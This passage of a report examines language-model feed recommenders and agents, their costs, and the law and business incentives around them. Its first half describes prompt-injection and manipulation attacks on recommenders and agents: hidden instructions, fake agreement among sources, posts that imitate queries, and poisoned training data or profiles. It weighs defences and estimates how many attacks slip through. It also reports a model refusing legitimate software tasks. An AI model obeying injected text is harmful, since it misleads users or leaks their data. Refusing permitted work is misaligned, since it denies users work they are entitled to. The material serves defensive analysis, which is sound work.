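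When the system scores each post separately, it can't compare posts directly, so it can't easily detect that five posts tell the same story or choose the clearest of three explainers. It also has to repeat the user's request for every post. If the instructions and profile take 700 tokens and each post takes 300, scoring 500 posts separately uses 500,000 tokens instead of about 151,000. At GPT-6 Luna's price, that is 5 cents instead of 1.5. OpenAI's discount for repeated text would reduce the 5 cents to about 1.7, so losing direct comparison matters more than the added expense.

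#### Limited permissions

An agent that only finds posts does not need to send messages, spend money, install anything or see most of what the user has told other assistants. Removing those permissions prevents the worst outcomes even when every other defence fails. Designers also have to consider indirect leaks, since an agent can reveal a private detail by putting it in a search query.

Narrower permissions make an agent less convenient. Someone who wants it to read about a concert and buy the ticket has to confirm the purchase herself, and people who see many such requests may approve them without reading them. But narrower permissions can also make a cautious model easier to use. When Chen and colleagues changed four tasks so that the agent would only read and report, Claude stopped rejecting the legitimate software, although it still gave no useful answer in 75% of cases.

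Changing the agent's memory needs a separate permission. The simplest rule is that only the user's own words and actions can change her profile. The agent would then learn more slowly, because it could not draw conclusions from the posts it reads.

#### Distilled scorers

A system such as CTRL-Rec does its live scoring with encoders, which do not follow instructions, so they encode an order to rank a post first as they would any other text.

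Encoders have a different weakness. An author can't give an encoder instructions, but can imitate the posts it scores highly. In the Amazon test by Yin and colleagues, the attack that repeated the user's query did even better when the search step used embeddings, reaching the final three recommendations 59% of the time. Attackers may also get hostile examples into the training data, and the language model's errors in that data stay in the scorer until engineers retrain it.

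#### Detection

Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors. The best of them, Prompt Guard, raised no false alarms and detected most fixed instructions, but it missed nearly all the refined text that was most effective in the full system. After training on examples of the same seven attacks, it detected almost all of them.

Even a small false alarm rate becomes a serious problem when attacks are rare. In a test where one document in ten was hostile, about 29% of the trained detector's alarms were false. The published figures imply that it caught roughly 95% of the attacks and flagged about 4% of the harmless documents. If only one post in 1,000 were hostile, the same detector would flag more than 40 harmless posts for every hostile one. A system could lower the scores of flagged posts instead of removing them, but this would still penalise honest authors whose style looks suspicious.

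The trained detector will probably do worse against attacks it was not trained on. Warning the model about manipulation takes less work than training a detector, but is only partly effective. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a defensive prompt cut the attack success rate from 17% to 6% for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31% to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash.

#### Source reputation

Fake agreement works because a model counts sources without checking who controls them. A recommender could give less weight to new accounts and treat sources that appeared together or share an owner as one. Chen and colleagues recommend checks of this kind because such checks examine the evidence itself instead of looking for instructions. Tracking reputation also makes throwaway accounts less useful, which gives authors more reason to care how their future posts will be ranked.

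Attackers can evade account-age checks by buying or stealing old accounts, and the checks also penalise honest newcomers. An eyewitness who opens an account during a flood looks much like a spammer who opened one that morning. A recommender can reduce this harm by letting new accounts reach a small audience first, but the eyewitness's warning might then spread too late.

#### Tests against attackers who adapt

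Blocking every known attack does little to show whether a defence will stop a new one. Testers should know how the defence works, see the result of each attempt and have time to revise. The SIREN results suggest reporting attackers' success rate after 20 attempts as well as after one. Such tests cost money and must be repeated, because earlier results may not hold for a new model or different settings. For example, running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard software raised the success rate of fake institutional pages by 32 percentage points, while the same software lowered it for two other models.

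### The residual risk

Suppose one post in 1,000 is hostile and a user's agent reads 2,500 posts a day, from five visits with a shortlist of 500 each. The agent would encounter 2.5 hostile posts a day. If a filter stops 99% of them, 0.025 a day get through, or one every 40 days. Across a million users, 25,000 hostile posts get through each day.

The first of these figures is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it and on the filter.

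| Hostile posts | Share the filter stops | One gets through to each user every | Total per day, a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 400 days | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 40 days | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 8 days | 125,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 4 days | 250,000 |

A post that passes the filter still has to influence the model. Across all the attacks and models that Chen and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 13.4%. At that rate, the 25,000 posts that pass each day would produce about 3,350 successful manipulations. At the 0.3% rate for hidden instructions, they would produce 75.

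Even 25,000 successful injections a day would be tolerable in a system where an injection can only misrank the post that contains it. A million such users would receive scores for 2.5 billion posts a day, so injections would corrupt one score in 100,000, far fewer than the model would get wrong through ordinary error. The same number would be alarming for agents with access to email and bank accounts, because if only one in 100 led to a leak or an unwanted payment, 250 people would be harmed every day.

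Even rare attacks add up when a recommender stores a profile of each user. If one attack every 40 days planted a false note in a user's profile, and she took 200 days to notice and remove each one, her profile would contain about five false notes at any time.

The averages also don't show whether such failures are concentrated in a few posts. The filter treats a given post the same way for every user, so a post that gets past it can reach everyone whose agent finds it. The 25,000 might be 25 posts that each reached 1,000 people, all promoting the same product or rumour. Using several different models would make this less likely but would cost more. A platform can also limit how far a new post spreads until a person or a stronger model has checked it.

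### Whether this is worse than manipulation today

Defenders of language-model recommenders can reply that people already manipulate feeds on a large scale by buying likes, running networks of fake accounts and writing posts to provoke angry replies, which X's value model rewarded. Ranking posts by their content would remove that reward, and engineers could rescan old posts whenever they learned of a new trick.

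This reply is reasonable for a model that scores posts one at a time and supplies one term in a larger formula. An author who fools it gains a limited advantage, probably smaller than provocation can bring under engagement ranking. It would also help to keep some evidence from readers' behaviour in the ranking, because an attacker would then have to fake that behaviour as well as fool the model. No study has measured both kinds of manipulation on the same feed, so the comparison with provocation is inferred from how the systems work.

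The reply is weaker when a model controls the whole ranking. Buying thousands of convincing accounts takes money and time, whereas writing a paragraph takes almost no money or time, and the same paragraph may work on every service that uses the model. Faked popularity also leaves traces that a well-written false claim may not, such as accounts created on the same day.

The comparison does not hold for an agent that can act. A manipulated feed can waste a user's evening or mislead her about a product or a politician, but it cannot forward her messages or install software, as a manipulated agent could. People who want an agent to do these things can keep it separate from the one that reads strangers' posts.

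## Access to content, business incentives and law

A recommender that ranks well and resists manipulation still needs posts to rank, a place to show them, and someone to pay for the computing. It can get these in three ways. A platform can adopt the new ranking for its own feed. An outside company can rank the platform's posts for users who choose its service, an arrangement called middleware. Or a user's own agent can gather posts from many places and build the feed itself.

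| | Platform adopts it | Middleware | User's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | The platform | The user, and on a closed network the platform too | The user, though any site can try to block the agent |
| Who pays | Mostly advertisers, as now | The provider, unless it finds subscribers or grants | The user, or a company that hopes to profit from the agent |
| Who holds the data | The platform | The platform, with some of it going to the provider | The user if the agent runs on her device, otherwise largely its supplier |

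### Why platforms rarely switch

*Better Feeds*, a 2025 policy report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, attributes the scarcity of alternatives more to incentives than to technology. Longer visits bring a company more advertising income and also give it more data for targeting advertisements, which makes engagement even more valuable.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the most promising ranking cut time on Facebook by about 7%. If income fell in proportion, a feed that earned $10 billion a year would lose $700 million. The loss could be smaller, since the benefits of better posts can take months to appear, but a product team that has to show growth this quarter has little reason to wait for them.

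KGI's explanation fits bridging and survey predictions well, because a platform can add either one to its existing formula. Pinterest, for example, trains the models behind its home feed, search and related pins partly on surveys about what users find helpful, beautiful or inspiring, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. The explanation fits language-model agents less well, because running a separate search for every user would be expensive even for a willing company.

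### Middleware on closed platforms

Middleware would let people keep their friends and followers on a platform and change only who ranks the posts they see. One user might pick a ranking from a university and another a ranking from a newspaper. The providers would compete, and no single company would set the default for everyone.

On a closed platform, however, a provider needs the owner's cooperation to fetch posts, change their order in the app, and learn how readers responded. Cooperating would help a rival reduce the owner's advertising income. A browser extension can work without the owner's cooperation, but only on computers and mostly with posts that the platform has already shortlisted.

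US courts have also let platforms shut such companies out. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a user's accounts on several social networks, much as a feed agent might. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in Facebook's favour against the company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their login details with it. A company that keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law.

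Middleware providers also lack an obvious source of income, because they pay for the computing while the platform keeps the advertising revenue. They could charge a subscription, but few people are used to paying for a feed. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, scoring five shortlists a day costs about $27 per user a year. A subscription of $3 a month would cover that and leave about $9 a year for staff, storage and other expenses.

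Platforms can also fairly object on privacy grounds, because a user's feed contains posts that friends shared with her without agreeing to let a ranking company read them. A ranker that ran entirely on her device would avoid most of this problem, but it would have to use a small model.

### What open protocols change

Bluesky lets users switch between feeds built by independent developers. Its posts are public and its protocol lets outside software collect them, so developers do not have to negotiate with a platform that might lose money by giving them access. This is why MySky and Bonsai could choose their own candidate posts.

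Openness doesn't cover a feed's running costs, however. Even with Luna, a feed the size of MySky would spend about $1.6 million a year scoring a separate shortlist at every visit, so independent feeds have a strong reason to label each post once and reuse the labels for all users.

The bigger limit is that an open protocol removes the gatekeeper only for posts by people who have already joined the network. A Bluesky feed cannot include someone who posts only on Facebook, and that person has little reason to move while their friends are still there.

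### Agents that act inside a user's account

An agent could access the cousin's posts through the user's existing Facebook account. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading test case on whether a company can forbid this. The case concerns shopping, but a feed agent would raise much the same question.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

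The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026, and its reasoning depended on how the software works. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they treated the assistant as a tool, and that only a person or company can break the anti-hacking law. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

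Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity's agent (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), so the agent could keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit returned to the district court.

After the decision, a feed agent that reads Facebook through the user's own browser looks safer under the CFAA than one that logs in from its own servers. But the judges limited their ruling to "access" under the anti-hacking laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and said that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

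A social network could therefore ban agents in its terms and suspend the accounts of people who use them. That threat would deter many users, since they could lose years of photographs and contacts. Social networks also have more reason than Amazon to oppose agents. Amazon still makes a sale when an agent does the shopping, but a social network earns nothing from a visit if a feed agent leaves out the advertisements.

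Suppliers may also face legal risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the opinion invites courts to look closely at how a supplier helps its users, and that at some undefined point the supplier could become the responsible party. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which, as he understands it, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. The supplier of an agent that collects posts on a company's servers while the user is asleep would probably be closer to being held responsible than the supplier of an agent the user starts herself.

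Winning the right to use an agent would also not solve the privacy problem, because a feed agent that worked like Comet's assistant would send screenshots of friends' private posts to the company that supplies it.

### The case for agents that serve only the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that who controls an agent matters more than what it can do. Companies control "platform agents" and design them to serve the companies' interests. An "agent advocate" represents the user alone, as a lawyer represents a client. Present platforms deal with both sides of an exchange, take a cut and decide how the two sides may interact.

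They expect platform agents to make several existing problems worse. Today's recommenders rely on statistical patterns across billions of people and influence any one person only slightly. An agent that handled someone's messages, shopping and reading would hold as much information about her as a close friend has, so the company that owned it could influence her much more precisely. The agent could affect how she interprets the news as well as which news she sees, for instance by expressing approval of some of her tastes and not others. After several years she would find it hard to switch, because a new agent would have to learn everything about her again.

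Kapoor and colleagues consider this the default outcome. Platforms already have the users and the data, and they need a return on their investment in AI.

An agent advocate would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine feeds from several networks, which would make it easier to leave any one of them. It might also help pay writers when nobody sees the advertisements beside their work. Few readers would bother to decide whether an article is worth two cents, but an agent could make thousands of such decisions. Kapoor and colleagues suggest the agent could inspect an article and provably erase it if it was not worth the price, so the publisher would lose nothing. Publishers would still have to accept the arrangement, and no large market works this way yet.

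To make such agents possible, they want governments to support three things:

- public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own
- open standards that let agents work together, with credentials that identify an agent and can certify its duty to its user
- competition rules that stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps require them to provide an official way for authorised agents to fetch data

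*Amazon v. Perplexity* limits the use of anti-hacking law against agents, but it does not require any website to give them access. Competition rules would fill that gap.

One objection to agents is that their suppliers also want profits. A company could begin by serving its users, then accept money from news sites for better placement or turn itself into a platform. Kapoor and colleagues raise this objection and reply that their proposed policies would help. They also argue that conditions are better than in earlier attempts to decentralise the internet, because a company can build an agent without a platform's cooperation and use it to weaken the platform's hold on its users.

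This explains how an agent that serves its user's interests could enter the market, but not why it would continue to serve them. Charging users directly would reduce a supplier's need for other income, but the supplier could still sell placement. Open models and data portability are central to the proposal because users would be better protected if they could inspect the software and take their profile to a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that, even with an honest supplier, developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will follow its user's interests. Their case is strongest for rules on access and portability, because these would make it easier to leave a bad supplier as well as a bad platform.

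### The Better Feeds proposals

Most people will probably keep using the feed their platform gives them, and *Better Feeds* is mainly about improving that feed. KGI wants three sets of requirements:

- Disclosure: Platforms would publish the input data and weights in their recommenders, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build the recommenders.
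- Choices and defaults: Platforms would offer several recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and would have to honour the preferences users set. Minors would get a long-term-value feed by default. A platform that knew too little about what benefits minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed instead.
- Long-term tests: Platforms would continuously run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits.

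The requirement to publish teams' metrics may be the most useful part of the disclosure rules. A company could publish reasonable weights while promoting the engineers who raise viewing time, and those engineers would soon find other ways to raise it. Weights also reveal less when a neural network produces the final score directly. In that design, according to KGI, the company assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and trains the network on the results, so a disclosure rule would need to cover those values too.

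The proposal's weak point is its definition of long-term value. KGI defines it as outcomes that match people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, but lets each platform decide how to achieve them. This flexibility accommodates the differences between a video service and a professional network, but it also lets a company choose a convenient measure, such as long-term retention. *Better Feeds* lists retention as a clear signal, even though people may also return out of habit. Published year-long tests would make a poor choice easier to spot if they included measures other than retention.

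KGI wrote these proposals with US free speech law in mind, and warns that courts might still reject legislation based on them. For other countries it goes further and proposes long-term value as the default for all users and regular publication of samples of the most widely seen public posts.

### What the law requires in late 2026

A law can require platforms to give users an off switch for personalisation. It can also require an alternative feed that ranks posts for something better than engagement. The binding rules in this table require only the off switch, though some require personalisation to be off by default.

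| Rule | Whom it protects | Duty concerning the feed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | Disclose the recommender's main parameters | Disclosure |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Users of platforms with over 45 million EU users | Offer at least one option without profiling | Off switch |
| Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act | Users in Minnesota | Disclose how quality and users' explicit preferences weigh against engagement | Disclosure |
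| California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act | Minors | Limit personalised feeds unless a parent consents | Off by default |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from 25 January 2027 | Minors | No personalised feed unless a parent consents | Off by default |
| Meta's 2026 settlement | Teenagers on Facebook and Instagram | Offer a chronological feed | Off switch |
| *Better Feeds* (a proposal) | All users, with a default for minors | Offer a feed designed for long-term value | Alternative feed |

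#### The European Union

Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a recommender option that isn't based on profiling. A feed that showed everyone in a country the same most-liked posts could meet this requirement while still rewarding engagement, but a bridging feed that learned from each user's reactions probably could not.

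Tech and Social Cohesion describes a Dutch ruling that Meta must make its non-profiling feeds easy to reach and keep them on once a user has chosen them. The court called Meta's practice of switching users back to profiled feeds a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates users.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks from their recommenders, such as the spread of disinformation, and to undergo independent audits. Reducing these risks might lead a company to change the default ranking for everyone, but the requirement does not specify what the new ranking should optimise for.

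#### US states

New York's rules ban what the state calls addictive feeds for minors unless a parent consents. *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein, reports that the ban covers platforms where personalised feeds account for at least 20% of user engagement. The ban exempts most services with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 minors, and it applies only where the company actually knows that the user is a minor.

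The definition depends on whether a feed uses stored information about the user, not on what it optimises. A feed that learned which videos a teenager regretted watching would apparently need a parent's consent, as would one that maximised viewing time. KGI argues that such laws regulate the wrong thing, because good alternatives also need personalisation. A legislator could answer that inspectors can far more easily check whether a feed uses personal data than whether it provides long-term value.

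Free speech law makes more ambitious requirements harder to impose. In late 2024 a federal judge allowed California's limits on minors' feeds to take effect. According to KGI, the judge distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as moderation choices, from functional parts, such as optimising for time spent. Meta (2025) challenged the limits in a November 2025 lawsuit, arguing that they unconstitutionally stop it from curating posts for teenagers.

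If courts keep that distinction, a law against maximising viewing time would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a law requiring platforms to favour constructive posts, which would look like the state choosing a viewpoint. Disclosure rules also carry some legal risk. The Ninth Circuit found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech. Minnesota's law requires platforms to disclose information about ranking and about any product experiment on more than 1,000 users.

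#### Meta's settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled with attorneys general from most US states, and separately with Texas (AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026)). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the multistate deal guarantees $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable restrictions and payments.

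The terms of Meta's settlement last ten years. By default, teenagers get a two-hour daily limit and lose access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Teenagers can also choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Meta says it will periodically remind them of this option and that parents can require it.

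The settlement hides like counts by default but leaves the personalised feed on. Few people change a default, so the option to turn the feed off may reach few teenagers. Reminders should help, but critics whom Bansal and Hendrix interviewed object that the settlement leaves default algorithms and infinite scroll in place and relies too much on parents. The Daily Journal reported that the judge largely supported the deal but asked how it would work for teenagers whose parents cannot or will not monitor their accounts.

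An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never learn how many teenagers chose the chronological feed or whether it helped them.
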